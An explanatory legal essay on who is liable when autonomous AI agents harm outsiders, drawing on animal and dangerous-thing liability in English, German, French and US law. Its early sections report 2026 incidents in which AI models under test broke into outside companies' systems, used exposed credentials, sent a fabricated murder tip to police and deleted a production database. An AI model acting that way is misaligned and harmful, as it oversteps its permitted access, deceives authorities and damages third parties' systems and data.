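# What oversight should excuse the operator of an autonomous system that does harm

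## How the law decides who pays when something in your keeping does harm

The private law of liability for animals and dangerous things sets out when a person who keeps a dog, a herd of cattle or a hazardous machine must compensate a stranger it injures. Some keepers must pay however careful they were, while others must pay only if the victim shows that they were careless.

Autonomous systems raise the same problem. They are machines or programs that choose their own steps toward a goal, so the people running them cannot foresee each act. Examples include delivery robots and AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks over many steps). A firm that runs such a system often has people or software watching it, and when the system harms an outsider, the firm will tend to argue that it supervised the system properly. How far that argument excuses the firm is unsettled.

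The *keeper* of an animal or thing is the person who controls it, has the use of it and is legally liable for the harm it does. The *operator* of an AI system is the person or firm that puts it to work and can direct, watch or stop it. The *developer* is the firm that built or trained it. One company can be both operator and developer, as happened in 2026.

### The incidents of July and October 2026

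Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced the July incident on the 16th in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, without knowing whose agent was responsible.

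Five days later OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the agent was its own. During an internal test of hacking skill, several of its models, including one it had never released, had sought the answers in Hugging Face's database. They had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI had run the test in what it called a highly isolated environment, and had left off safeguards that it applies to released models in order to measure the tested models' full ability.

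OpenAI's rival Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs at the end of July and found that its models had broken into three organisations (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on milder misbehaviour that included sending sensitive forms to real websites. The Philadelphia police disclosed that they had received one of those forms. On 18 July a model under test had sent them an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, worded as though it came from someone who might know about the case (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The department's system flagged it as spam, and it never reached the unit that vets such reports. Anthropic found the tip on 28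 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called "unacceptable". Other agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026).

Senior figures in and around the Trump administration responded that existing liability law, applied by the courts, would do more for AI safety than new rules. Members of Congress have since proposed bills. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that American courts have set few precedents on who owes damages when an agent goes rogue, or on how careful a company must be. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, is more optimistic and argues that the law can deal with many ordinary errors, though harder questions begin when delegation turns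 into loss of control. Both assessments depend on rules that long predate AI.

### What a claim for damages requires

A person who wants compensation from a stranger sues in tort, the part of private law that deals with wrongs other than breach of contract. To win, the claimant needs a harm, a causal link between the defendant and that harm, and a legal reason why the defendant should pay, called the basis of liability. The defendant may then raise defences.

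Harm means a loss that the courts will compensate, such as an injury, damaged property or, in narrower circumstances, lost money. Bad behaviour without such a loss is not enough to win a claim. The Philadelphia police had good reason to be angry about the false tip, but a spam filter stopped it, so the department would struggle to show a loss worth suing over. Hugging Face has a stronger case because it had to rebuild machines and pay specialists.

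To decide causation, courts usually first ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. With software, the claimant may have trouble even reaching that question. Between 16 and 21 July, Hugging Face had a detailed record of the intrusion, with more than 17,000 logged events, but could not have named a defendant.

A free and deliberate act by another person can sometimes break the chain of causation. An operator might also argue that an agent broke it by choosing its own steps, but a program, like a dog, is not a person in law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, infers from this that responsibility will fall on the people who wrote the instructions and granted the authority. That is a commentator's forecast, which no court has to follow, but it is consistent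 with how judges have treated animals.

Defences concern the claimant's own conduct. A victim who provoked the dog or knowingly accepted the risk may recover nothing, while one who was merely careless usually recovers reduced damages.

In English and American courts, the party who must prove a point has to show that it is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, that party loses on the point, so who must prove what can decide a case.

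### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

There are three main bases of liability for harm done by an animal or thing.

| Basis of liability | What the victim must prove | How the keeper can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The harm, a failure by the keeper to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm | By casting enough doubt on any of those points, or by a defence based on the victim's conduct |
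| Presumed fault | The harm, and that the keeper's animal or thing caused it | By proving reasonable care, by proving that such care would not have prevented the harm, or by a defence based on the victim's conduct |
| Strict liability | The harm, that the animal or thing caused it, and that it is of a kind the strict rule covers | Only by a defence such as the victim's own conduct |

Fault liability, which English-speaking lawyers call negligence, is the ordinary rule for accidents. Keepers are liable if they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they meant no harm. Reasonable care is the care a sensible person in the keeper's position would have taken, given what that person could foresee. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,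 companies say*. The lack of malice would matter to a prosecutor, but it would not be a defence to a negligence claim.

Even so, Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for animals*, finds that people who sue in negligence over harm done by an animal in England generally lose. In *Whippey v Jones*, a Great Dane off his lead in a Leeds park bounded into a runner, who fell down a slope and badly broke his ankle. The dog had never jumped up at anyone, though he had barked at people from a few metres away. The court held that a reasonable owner would not have expected the collision, and the runner got no compensation. In *McKenny v Foster*, a cow whose calf the farmer had taken away that morning climbed a high gate, jumped a twelve-foot cattle grid and reached the road, where a car hit her. The crash killed the passenger and badly injured the driver. The farmer was not negligent, because the cow had parted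 quietly from two earlier calves and no one could have predicted such an escape.

A keeper can still be liable when his animals have a clean record. In *Draper v Hodder* seven Jack Russell terriers ran onto a neighbour's premises and bit a small child more than a hundred times. The experts knew of no similar attack by the breed. But the owner knew that his dogs roamed and scavenged as a pack, and the court held that he should have foreseen the danger to a small child and put up a fence.

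Under strict liability, a keeper must pay for the harm however careful he was. Until Parliament replaced the older English rule with the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a wild animal was liable without proof of fault. The keeper of a tame animal was liable on the same terms if he actually knew of its vicious tendency, called a *known propensity*. In *McQuaker v Goddard*, a camel crushed a visitor's hand at a London zoo. The visitor lost because the court classed camels as domestic animals and the zoo did not know that this camel was prone to biting.

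*Mirvahedy v Henley* shows how much the basis of liability can matter. Three horses escaped from their field onto a road, where a driver collided with one of them. The driver's claim in negligence failed, but the claim under the strict rule of the 1971 Act succeeded in the House of Lords by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, in the majority, set out the policy arguments on each side. For strict liability, the keeper chooses to have an animal that he knows can be dangerous in some circumstances. Against it, everyone has to put up with the ordinary risks of common animals as "part of the normal give and take of life". He thought that Parliament had already weighed these arguments and that the judges' task was to apply the statute. Mulheron observes that, in practice, the strict rule has put the loss on the keeper more often than on the victim.

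Presumed fault lies between the two. It keeps reasonable care as the test but moves the burden of proof to the keeper. The German Civil Code applies such a rule to domestic animals that serve the keeper's trade or livelihood. A farmer whose working dog bites a visitor must pay unless he proves that he supervised it with proper care, or that proper care would not have prevented the bite. The usual argument for such a rule is that the farmer knows how he trained and watched the dog, while the visitor can prove only that it bit him. English and American judges sometimes reach a similar result by inferring carelessness from the accident itself, but they do so case by case.

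### A delivery robot and an office agent

Two invented cases show how the rules would work for autonomous systems.

In one example, a firm runs delivery robots on city pavements. A supervisor in a control room watches the camera feed and can stop a robot with a button. One afternoon a robot swerves around a bin and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks her hip.

In the other, an architecture firm uses an AI agent to keep its project folders in order. The agent logs every action, and an employee receives a prompt to approve any deletion before it happens. The firm shares a client's online workspace with an engineering company, with which it has no contract. An employee approves a clean-up of "unused" folders, and the agent deletes the engineers' drawings. Brinsa recounts a similar incident from April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the storage volume that held the main database of PocketOS,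 a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS was using the agent itself, however, whereas the engineers lost their work to another firm's agent.

Under fault liability, the pedestrian hit by the robot must show that the firm did something badly. If the supervisor was looking at a phone, that would be careless, but the pedestrian must also prove that an attentive supervisor would have prevented the accident. If the robot swerved half a second before it hit her, no one could have pressed the button in time, so the supervisor's inattention made no difference. The pedestrian would need a different complaint, for example that the firm let its robots travel too fast near people.

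Under presumed fault, she need only show that the robot knocked her down and that she broke her hip. The firm must then prove that it took proper care in setting the robot's speed, training the supervisor and watching the feed, or that proper care would not have prevented the injury. If the video is missing, the firm will find this harder to prove, whereas under fault liability she would have had to prove the firm's carelessness without it. Under strict liability, if it covers pavement robots, the firm pays whether or not the supervisor was alert.

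The engineers face an extra difficulty at the start, because a court may class the deleted files as a purely financial loss rather than damaged property, and negligence law compensates such loss only in limited situations. If they overcome this, fault liability requires them to show, for example, that the architects gave the agent power to delete folders it had no need to touch, or that the employee approved the clean-up without reading the list. Most of the evidence is in the architects' logs, which the engineers will have to obtain through the court.

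Under presumed fault, the architects would produce those logs themselves, but the logs might hurt their case. Logging a deletion does not prevent it, and if the log shows that the prompt listed two hundred folders without naming their owners, the employee's click is weak evidence of care. Under strict liability, the architects would pay even if the prompt had been clear and the employee had read every line. In all three situations, they could still argue that the engineers should have kept a backup, and that argument might reduce the damages.

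### When "it was supervised" is an answer

Under both fault liability and presumed fault, whether the keeper pays depends on how he behaved, and supervision is a large part of that behaviour. In a negligence case, the victim has to prove fault, and evidence of good supervision helps the keeper contest that proof. Where the law presumes fault, the keeper has to prove either that he supervised adequately or that adequate supervision would not have prevented the harm, which lawyers can call a *supervision defence*. Under strict liability, payment depends on the thing and the damage it did. An owner who checks his tiger's cage every hour can expect fewer accidents than one who forgets to lock it, but if the tiger gets out and does the same harm, he pays just as much.

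If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, the trial would focus on the isolated test environment and the missing safeguards. Neither side would need to mention them under a rule of strict liability.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody liable under existing law (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A careless operator would still face a negligence claim, so the gap is widest when the operator was careful and the harm happened anyway. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the danger agents pose to third parties. The harm that still occurs when everyone has taken reasonable care is the *residual loss*. The victim bears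 it under fault liability and presumed fault, while strict liability shifts it to the keeper.

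## Who counts as the keeper of an animal, a machine or an AI system

Strict liability and presumed fault both fall on the keeper, so neither rule helps a victim who cannot identify one. The keeper is the person who controls the animal or thing and has the use of it. The keeper is often, but not always, the owner. Suppose a finance company owns a horse and leases it to a riding school. The school decides who rides the horse and pays for its feed, a livery yard looks after it during the holidays, and a customer rides it for an hour. The school is the keeper. The yard is a minder, someone who supervises an animal for another person, and the customer is only a user. A machine also has a maker, who usually loses control of it once it is sold.

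English, German and French law use different tests for who counts as the keeper of an animal. Their rules on animals do not cover software, and German courts could not easily extend them to it. Mayrhofer's *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie* (2023), a study of liability for people, animals and machines that act on their own, reports that most German lawyers think judges may not extend strict liability by analogy. These tests are still the obvious starting point for a court or legislature that has to decide who is the keeper of an AI system.

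### England: ownership or possession

In England the finance company would be a keeper too. Under section 6 of the *Animals Act 1971*, anyone who owns or possesses an animal is its keeper. The head of a household is also a keeper if a member under sixteen owns or possesses the animal. So one dog can have several keepers at once, and an owner who is abroad when it bites someone is still one of them. The household rule had a parallel in the older law on known propensity. Mulheron mentions a case in which a nine-year-old girl's knowledge that an animal was vicious was enough to make her father liable.

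Under the Act, a keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one, so he cannot escape responsibility by letting it run off. A passer-by who takes in a stray to return it, or to stop it doing damage, does not become a keeper just by holding it. Section 6 has no such exception for vets or hauliers. The *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, a licensing statute, does exclude them, but the exception matters more there because possession is that Act's only test.

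What counts as possession is less clear. In *Bull v Helps*, a woman who kept two horses at the defendants' premises was leading them through a paddock. When she let go of one to open a gate, it reared and kicked her in the face. She claimed that the defendants had frightened the horses with a small tractor, and she sued them both in negligence and as keepers. She argued that they had control of the horse because they had sometimes brought it in for her in bad weather. The appeal court held that this was not enough, because someone who does not own an animal is its keeper only if they have active control of it at the time of the accident. *Doolan v Cornall* had already established that having an animal on your land does not make you its keeper.

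*Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024), by DWF, the law firm that won the case, goes further with its own example of a farrier who takes a horse out of its stable, ties it up and gets kicked while shoeing it. It concludes that the livery yard that looks after the horse would not be liable as a keeper, because the farrier had control. But a court might well decide that a yard which feeds and houses a horse every day does not give up possession by handing it to a farrier for half an hour.

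### Germany: control, interest and cost

German law calls the keeper of an animal or a car its *Halter*. For animals, the courts ask who has the power to make decisions about the animal, who pays for it in his own interest and who bears the economic risk of losing it. These criteria fit a riding school better than a company that finances its horses. Mayrhofer notes that a customer who rides for an hour does not become a Halter, but someone who takes charge of an animal for longer usually does. An intruder's actions do not necessarily end the keeper's liability. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, holds the keeper liable if burglars drive a horse out of its stable and it then runs onto the motorway of its own accord.

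Under § 834 of the Civil Code, a minder who takes over the supervision of an animal by contract is liable only for presumed fault. He can therefore defend himself by proving that he supervised the animal carefully, even when the keeper has no such defence. If a family leaves its pet dog at a boarding kennel and the dog bites a visitor, the family is strictly liable, but the kennel can avoid liability by proving that it was careful.

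The test for cars, including self-driving cars, is similar. The Halter is the person who uses the car on his own account for more than a very short time and has the power over it that such use requires. Delventhal (2025), in *Die Zukunft am Steuer*, a study of liability for self-driving cars, argues that this power need not include steering. Deciding why, where and when the car travels is enough, so a driverless car still has a Halter. A manufacturer that runs its own robotaxi fleet would be both maker and Halter. A customer who rents one of the cars for a longer period could become a Halter alongside the company, but a day's hire is too short.

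Under German road traffic law, a person who uses a car without the knowledge and consent of its keeper (Halter) is liable in the keeper's place. Delventhal applies this rule to a hacker who takes over the steering to cause damage, but other German authors doubt that steering a car from a distance counts as using it. Delventhal agrees that a hacker who merely copies data or stops the car is not using it, and the keeper then remains liable. The keeper is also liable, together with the hacker, if his own carelessness let the hacker in, for example because he failed to install security updates.

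### France: use, direction and control

The French Civil Code makes people liable, even without fault, for damage done by things in their keeping (*garde*). In the leading case, a thief stole a car from a Dr Franck and fatally injured a postman with it. In 1941 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, held that Franck was no longer the keeper because he had lost the use, direction and control of the car. France now has a separate statute for road accidents, but the courts still apply this test to other things. They presume that the owner is the keeper unless the owner shows that these powers had passed to someone else. For animals, the Code makes the owner or the person using the animal liable for the damage it does, even if it has strayed or escaped.

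The test is hard to apply when a thing does harm because of a flaw its holder could not have seen. In 1956 the Cour de cassation considered an oxygen cylinder that had exploded during delivery. The lower court had treated the carrier as keeper, and the Cour de cassation set that judgment aside because the lower court should have asked whether the carrier could watch and control everything inside the cylinder. The case led to a distinction between the keeper of a thing's behaviour and the keeper of its internal structure. The carrier is liable as keeper of the cylinder's behaviour if he drops it on someone's foot, but the manufacturer may be liable as keeper of its structure if an internal flaw makes it explode. French courts have used the distinction mainly for things with a dynamism of their own, such as pressurised gas, and product liability law now covers much of the same ground.

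### Agents on a developer's servers, downloaded models and agents that start agents

The architecture firm whose agent deleted the engineers' drawings would probably run it on the developer's servers. The firm chooses the agent's task, gives it access to the folders and can stop it. The developer owns the model and can change or withdraw it for everyone.

Under English law, if the model is the equivalent of the animal, the developer would be a keeper of every agent that its customers run, because it owns the model. Who has possession is less clear. *Bull v Helps* suggests that providing the server, like providing the paddock, is not enough, and that the architects had active control. But the developer also supplies the model that directs the agent, and a paddock owner supplies nothing comparable. A developer that filters an agent's requests while it works also has much more control than the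 defendants in that case.

The architects look like the Halter under the German test, at least if they use the agent regularly. They decide when and why it runs and pay for it in their own interest. The developer bears the cost of maintaining the model and the risk of losing it, so a court might treat it as a second Halter, like a company that rents out a car.

The French division seems to suit this case best, with the architects as keepers of the agent's behaviour and the developer as keeper of its structure. If an employee told the agent to delete everything in a shared folder, the fault lies in the behaviour. If the agent deleted files that it had clear orders to leave alone, the structure is the more likely cause. Most accidents will be harder to classify, because what an agent does depends on both its instructions and its training. An engineer can look for a crack in a cylinder, but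 often no one can show which part of a model's training led to a particular deletion. French lawyers also disagree about whether software is a "thing" for this purpose.

The keeper is easier to identify when a person downloads a model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds) and runs them on her own computer. She possesses a copy, decides what it does, pays for the electricity and gets the results. She would be the keeper under all three legal systems. The developer cannot watch or stop her copy and may not know that it exists. Releasing the weights is more like giving an animal away than letting it escape, so the English rule about lost animals would not keep the developer liable. In France, the developer might still be the keeper of the structure, but the argument is weaker than for a sealed cylinder because the user can change the weights.

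Some agents start other agents to do part of their work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers whether an agent may delegate in this way and who should be liable when harm occurs. The first agent cannot be the keeper of the second because it is not a legal person. If the first agent starts the second on the operator's account and with the operator's money, the operator is the natural keeper of both, even without having chosen the second, just as the owner of a mare normally owns her foal. If the first agent hires an agent that another company runs, that company controls the hired agent and may itself be a keeper or a minder.

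If an agent copied itself onto a stranger's machine, the stranger would not become its keeper under the English and German tests, because he would have it on his premises without controlling it. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face did not become a keeper of the agent that broke into its systems in July 2026. Under the English rule, the operator who lost control of the agent would remain liable until someone else took it over.

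### When a user becomes a manufacturer

A firm that further trains an existing model on its own data may also count as a manufacturer. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Mayrhofer argues that a user who retrains an agent can become a manufacturer under the German statute as it stood in 2023.

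Her test is whether the user makes his own decisions about design and production. A factory makes both decisions itself if it picks training data from its own production line, but it only carries out the developer's design if it trains the machine on exactly the data the developer prescribed. Mayrhofer also includes a user who merely chooses where an agent learns, such as the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who runs it in a particular flat. Others reject this and think that teaching a product through everyday use is generally not manufacture.

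The consequences depend on how much the training changes the product's safety. If the user receives an almost untrained agent and its conduct depends mainly on what he teaches it, Mayrhofer would make him a manufacturer of the whole system, jointly liable with the original developer. If he can only teach a care robot the doses of certain medicines, he would be liable for that part alone. She urges restraint in treating a change as one to the whole product, because otherwise a firm that updates a car's software could have to pay for its defective tyres. But this restraint burdens the victim, who must then work out whether the original system or the later training was defective.

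The EU has since included a version of this idea in its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Disputes about firms that retrain models will therefore mostly be about whether the retraining was a substantial modification.

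### The frontend and the backend operator

A family both controls its dog and benefits from it, but with a hosted agent, control and benefit are split among several parties. The architects get tidy folders, the developer gets a fee, and each controls something the other does not. The employee who approves deletions has some control but no benefit beyond her salary. A developer that gives its weights away may have neither control nor benefit once they have been downloaded.

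The EU's legislators have tried to sort this out. In October 2020 members voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law. It compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car, who controls a risk, and then divided the role in two:

- The *frontend operator* exercises a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation.
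- The *backend operator* continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and an essential support service, and so also has a degree of control over the risk.

The architects would be the frontend operator, and the developer hosting their agent would be the backend operator. Only the definition of a frontend operator includes benefit. A developer that only published its weights would not be a backend operator, because it provides no continuous service. The person running the downloaded copy would be a frontend operator.

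Both definitions depend on a very broad idea of control, which included any action that influences the system's operation and so how much it endangers others. A contractor who supplies the agent's input might meet that part of the test. The victim could have recovered the full sum from any operator, and the operators would then have divided it according to how much control each had. The victim would not have had to argue about shares, but the operators would still have had to, and the European Parliament itself acknowledged that establishing who controlled the risk can be extremely expensive or even impossible when systems are opaque.

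The boundary with product liability was also unsettled. Backend operators counted as operators only if product liability law did not already cover them, and the same resolution asked for that law to treat them as producers. The definitions never became law, but if the Commission had granted both requests, many developers would have fallen outside the new category.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) prefers to hold a single operator responsible for a high-risk system, so that the victim has one defendant and need not untangle overlapping liabilities. The operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. The aim is sensible, but this definition fits both the architects and their developer, and a statute would have to choose between them. As an alternative, Bertolini would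 accept liability for the provider and the deployer, as the EU's AI Act defines them, but that brings back two defendants.

### Who could say that they supervised

The operator who puts an agent to work can most naturally claim the excuse. The architects chose the agent's task and permissions, and they could watch it and stop it. A person running downloaded weights has a similar claim, because usually no one else can supervise that copy. If the architects paid an outside firm to monitor the agent, that firm would resemble the boarding kennel. The German rule for minders would excuse the firm if it proved that it had taken care, even where its client had no such excuse.

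A developer that hosts agents can also argue that its oversight should excuse it, if it monitors them and can suspend an account. Once it releases a model's weights, it can no longer supervise the model's use and can only defend how it built and tested the model. A firm that becomes a manufacturer by retraining a model has a similar problem, because good supervision is no defence to a claim that the product was defective. The employee who responds to the approval prompt is not the keeper, because she acts for her employer, but whether she read the list will matter a great deal to the employer's defence. A company that only rents out computing power, and has no control over what runs on it, should not need the excuse.

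In the July incident OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it could not point to anyone else who should have been watching.

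## What makes a thing so dangerous that careful supervision is no defence

A keeper who supervised his animal well still has to pay if it falls under strict liability. Legal systems use four tests to decide what falls there:

- the kind of thing it is, as with wild animals in England;
- a dangerous tendency that the keeper knew about;
- the activity, such as storing water in bulk or blasting rock;
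- the purpose for which the keeper has it, as with pets in Germany.

All four tests are older than software, and they do not even agree about elephants.

### Wild animals

In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), an elephant on public show attacked the claimant, and the company that kept it had to pay without any proof of carelessness. Lord Justice Bowen said that people "must not be wiser than the experience of mankind" in judging which animals are dangerous. Under his rule, anyone who keeps an animal from a class that experience shows to be dangerous takes the risk of whatever damage it does, even though some can be tamed. If the class is not dangerous, a person may safely keep the animal unless he knows that this particular one is likely to do harm. The Court of Appeal repeated the rule in *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), where a camel had crushed a visitor's hand.

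The judges reasoned that wild animals are dangerous because nobody has domesticated them. Judging an animal by its class also saves the victim from having to argue about its temperament when only the keeper knows the animal.

*Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957) shows how little supervision counts under this rule. Mr and Mrs Behrens, two performers with dwarfism, exhibited themselves in a booth beside the passage from a funfair to the circus ring. The circus's six Burmese elephants used the same passage, accompanied by their trainer, according to Casebriefsco's study brief, *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*. Somebody had brought a dog into the booth, against the circus's rules. The dog irritated a tame elephant, which knocked the booth down, according to the summary *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* by ICLR, which publishes the official law reports. Mrs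 Behrens was hurt and could not work.

In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd*, the circus had a trained elephant, a trainer on the spot and a sensible rule about dogs, but it still had to pay. According to Casebriefs' summary of the decision, an owner is strictly liable for a wild animal that gets out of his control, however tame it is. It made no difference that the elephant was not savage, or that someone else had brought the dog.

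The *Animals Act 1971* kept a test based on the kind of animal. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its fully grown animals are normally likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. An animal that hardly ever hurts anyone can therefore still belong to a dangerous species. The keeper is liable whether or not he knew of the danger.

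The remaining defences mostly concern the victim. The keeper is not liable if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault, or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk, though a keeper's employee does not accept a risk merely because it comes with the job. A trespasser cannot recover unless the keeper unreasonably kept the animal there as a guard. Under the older law, a little girl who wandered off at a circus and encountered a lion won her case because she was still there by invitation and not as a trespasser (ICLR's *Always keep a-hold of Nurse*).

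Classifying animals can be difficult. In *McQuaker*, the Court of Appeal treated the question as one of law for the judge, who could hear experts to inform himself. It classed the camel as domestic on the ground that no camels live wild anywhere, but some two-humped camels still do in China and Mongolia. Under the 1971 Act, the same camel would probably belong to a dangerous species, since only domestication in the British Islands counts under the Act.

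The opposite happened with elephants in Upper Burma. In 1900 a court there heard a claim from a man whose elephant had died of wounds inflicted by another owner's elephant. The judge refused to follow *Filburn*. He held that so many people in Burma worked with elephants that it would be "manifestly unjust" to make owners pay without proof of negligence or of a known vicious disposition. Elephants were no gentler in Burma than in an English circus, but people there had more use for them, which suggests that the test by kind depends on usefulness as well as danger.

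### Tame animals with a known propensity

Lawyers called a claim over a tame animal with a known tendency to do harm the *scienter* action, from the Latin for "knowingly". The keeper had to know that the animal was prone to the kind of harm it then did. Mulheron explains that his knowledge could come from watching the animal, from hearsay, or from an employee or relative who had charge of it. A keeper who knew that his animal was dangerous was in the same legal position as the keeper of a tiger.

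Section 2(2) of the *Animals Act 1971* now sets three conditions for animals that do not belong to a dangerous species:

- The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or normally have only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
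- The keeper knew of those characteristics, or an employee who had charge of the animal did. The knowledge of a child under sixteen who is also a keeper counts against the head of the household.

The keeper has the same defences as the keeper of a wild animal.

The second condition divided the House of Lords in *Mirvahedy v Henley*, the case of the three horses that escaped onto a road. Something had frightened them and they bolted, as any horse may. The owners argued that the Act was aimed at abnormal animals. The majority held that horses do not normally bolt but do so in the particular circumstance of a fright, and that the owners knew this. The claimant did not have to prove that these three had bolted before.

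On that reading, a "known propensity" includes much of what any experienced keeper knows about the species. A careful owner may well find this unfair. Mulheron partly blames an opaque statute that courts have read in favour of claimants. The government consulted on clarifying it in 2009, and two bills proposed amendments, but Parliament never changed it.

The *Third Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, makes keepers strictly liable for wild animals. For other animals, according to Mayrhofer, the victim must show that the animal had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its type, and that the keeper knew or had reason to know of it. The first requirement makes American law narrower, because it is not abnormal for a frightened horse to bolt, so the driver in *Mirvahedy* would probably have needed to prove negligence. The second makes it wider, because a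 keeper who ignored obvious warnings cannot rely on his ignorance.

The official commentary to the Restatement justifies this leniency on the grounds that most animals are safe and useful. It counts the companionship of household pets as a use, though one critic, Simons, has pointed out that a pet tiger can be a companion too.

### Reservoirs and boilers

The defendants in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) were mill owners who hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. The site lay above old mine shafts loosely filled with soil and rubbish. The builders noticed the shafts but did not take proper care over them, and when the reservoir filled, the water broke through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owners had to pay for the damage even though they had taken no part in the work and did not know of any weakness.

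The judgments, which Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints, adopt a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn set out in the court below. A person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Blackburn thought this fair because no harm could have happened if the owner had not brought the thing there. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. The owner can still plead that the victim caused the escape, and perhaps that an act of God did. Leaving the job to professionals did not excuse the mill owners.

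English courts have since narrowed the rule. It protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury, so the pedestrian whose hip the delivery robot broke could not use it.

In February 1864 a steam boiler exploded at a paper mill in Schuylerville, New York, and flew through several of a neighbour's buildings. At the first trial the judge treated the company's care as irrelevant, and the neighbour won $3,420. A higher court ordered a new trial, and in *Losee v Buchanan* (1873) a New York appeal court confirmed that the neighbour had to prove fault. It distinguished an earlier case in which a canal company had blasted rock onto a house and paid without proof of carelessness. It reasoned that the blasting necessarily caused the damage, whereas a boiler in careful hands does not normally explode. The court also thought the right to undisturbed property had exceptions "made necessary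 by the exigencies of business and society".

Under the modern American test, set out in the *Third Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting is the standard example. Driving causes far more deaths but is too common to qualify. Many courts still use an older test with six factors, including the activity's value to the community.

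### Pets and working animals in Germany

Under § 833 of the German Civil Code, animal keepers are strictly liable, except that keepers of working domestic animals are only presumed to be at fault. The exception dates from 1908, when the chambers of agriculture pressed for relief for small farmers who depended on their animals. Keepers of wild animals remain strictly liable even if the animals provide their living.

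Mayrhofer defends the exception, which most critics of this distinction want to abolish. She argues that people can control domestic animals fairly well, so harm that nobody could have prevented is less common than with wild ones. In her view, the danger is considerable, but it justifies strict liability only when it is also "unnecessary", meaning that the animal serves nobody except its keeper.

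Her argument is partly economic. Strict liability can discourage people from keeping animals, and she thinks the public would lose little from having fewer pets, whereas fewer working animals would mean less choice and higher prices. She also argues from fairness. Someone hurt by a working dog benefits at least indirectly, as a consumer, from the use of such animals, but someone hurt by a neighbour's pet gets nothing from it. She does not rely on the old worry that small businesses could not insure themselves, because such insurance is now usual.

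She gives too little weight to the pleasure people take in their pets. The American commentary treats a dog's companionship as a reason to spare its keeper strict liability, whereas German law treats the dog as a luxury and holds its keeper strictly liable. Other countries treat all animal keepers alike. France holds them strictly liable, while Austria and Switzerland presume they were at fault.

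German courts have also struggled to say what counts as work. The Federal Court of Justice accepted a police dog in 1972, although the state has no profession in the ordinary sense. In 2010 it rejected a therapy horse that its keeper used for non-commercial reasons. Mayrhofer finds this unconvincing, since the public benefits more from a therapy horse than from most farm animals. She would rewrite the exception to cover every animal kept in the public interest, perhaps using the list of charitable purposes in tax law.

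A strictly liable keeper can still rely on the victim's conduct to reduce or avoid liability. Mayrhofer would normally deny compensation to a rider who mounts a horse for her own benefit and falls when it bolts, because she has taken over control of the horse and the benefit of using it. The Federal Court of Justice usually only reduces the damages.

### Whether a class of models is a species

To apply the test by kind to AI, a court would first have to choose the kind. "Artificial intelligence" is far too broad, since it includes spam filters. English law already allows narrower groups for animals, because the definition of species in the *Animals Act 1971* includes sub-species and varieties. Grouping all copies of one model together is not quite right either. Their identical weights make them more alike than any two elephants, but their behaviour also depends on their instructions, their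 safeguards and the systems they can reach. A rule that classified models by name would put the model in OpenAI's July test, which ran without the usual safeguards, in the same kind as a customer's office assistant.

Classifying the model together with its powers would make more sense. One such class might be agents that can run programs on the open internet without the developer's usual safeguards. The architects' agent, which can only tidy folders, would fall outside it.

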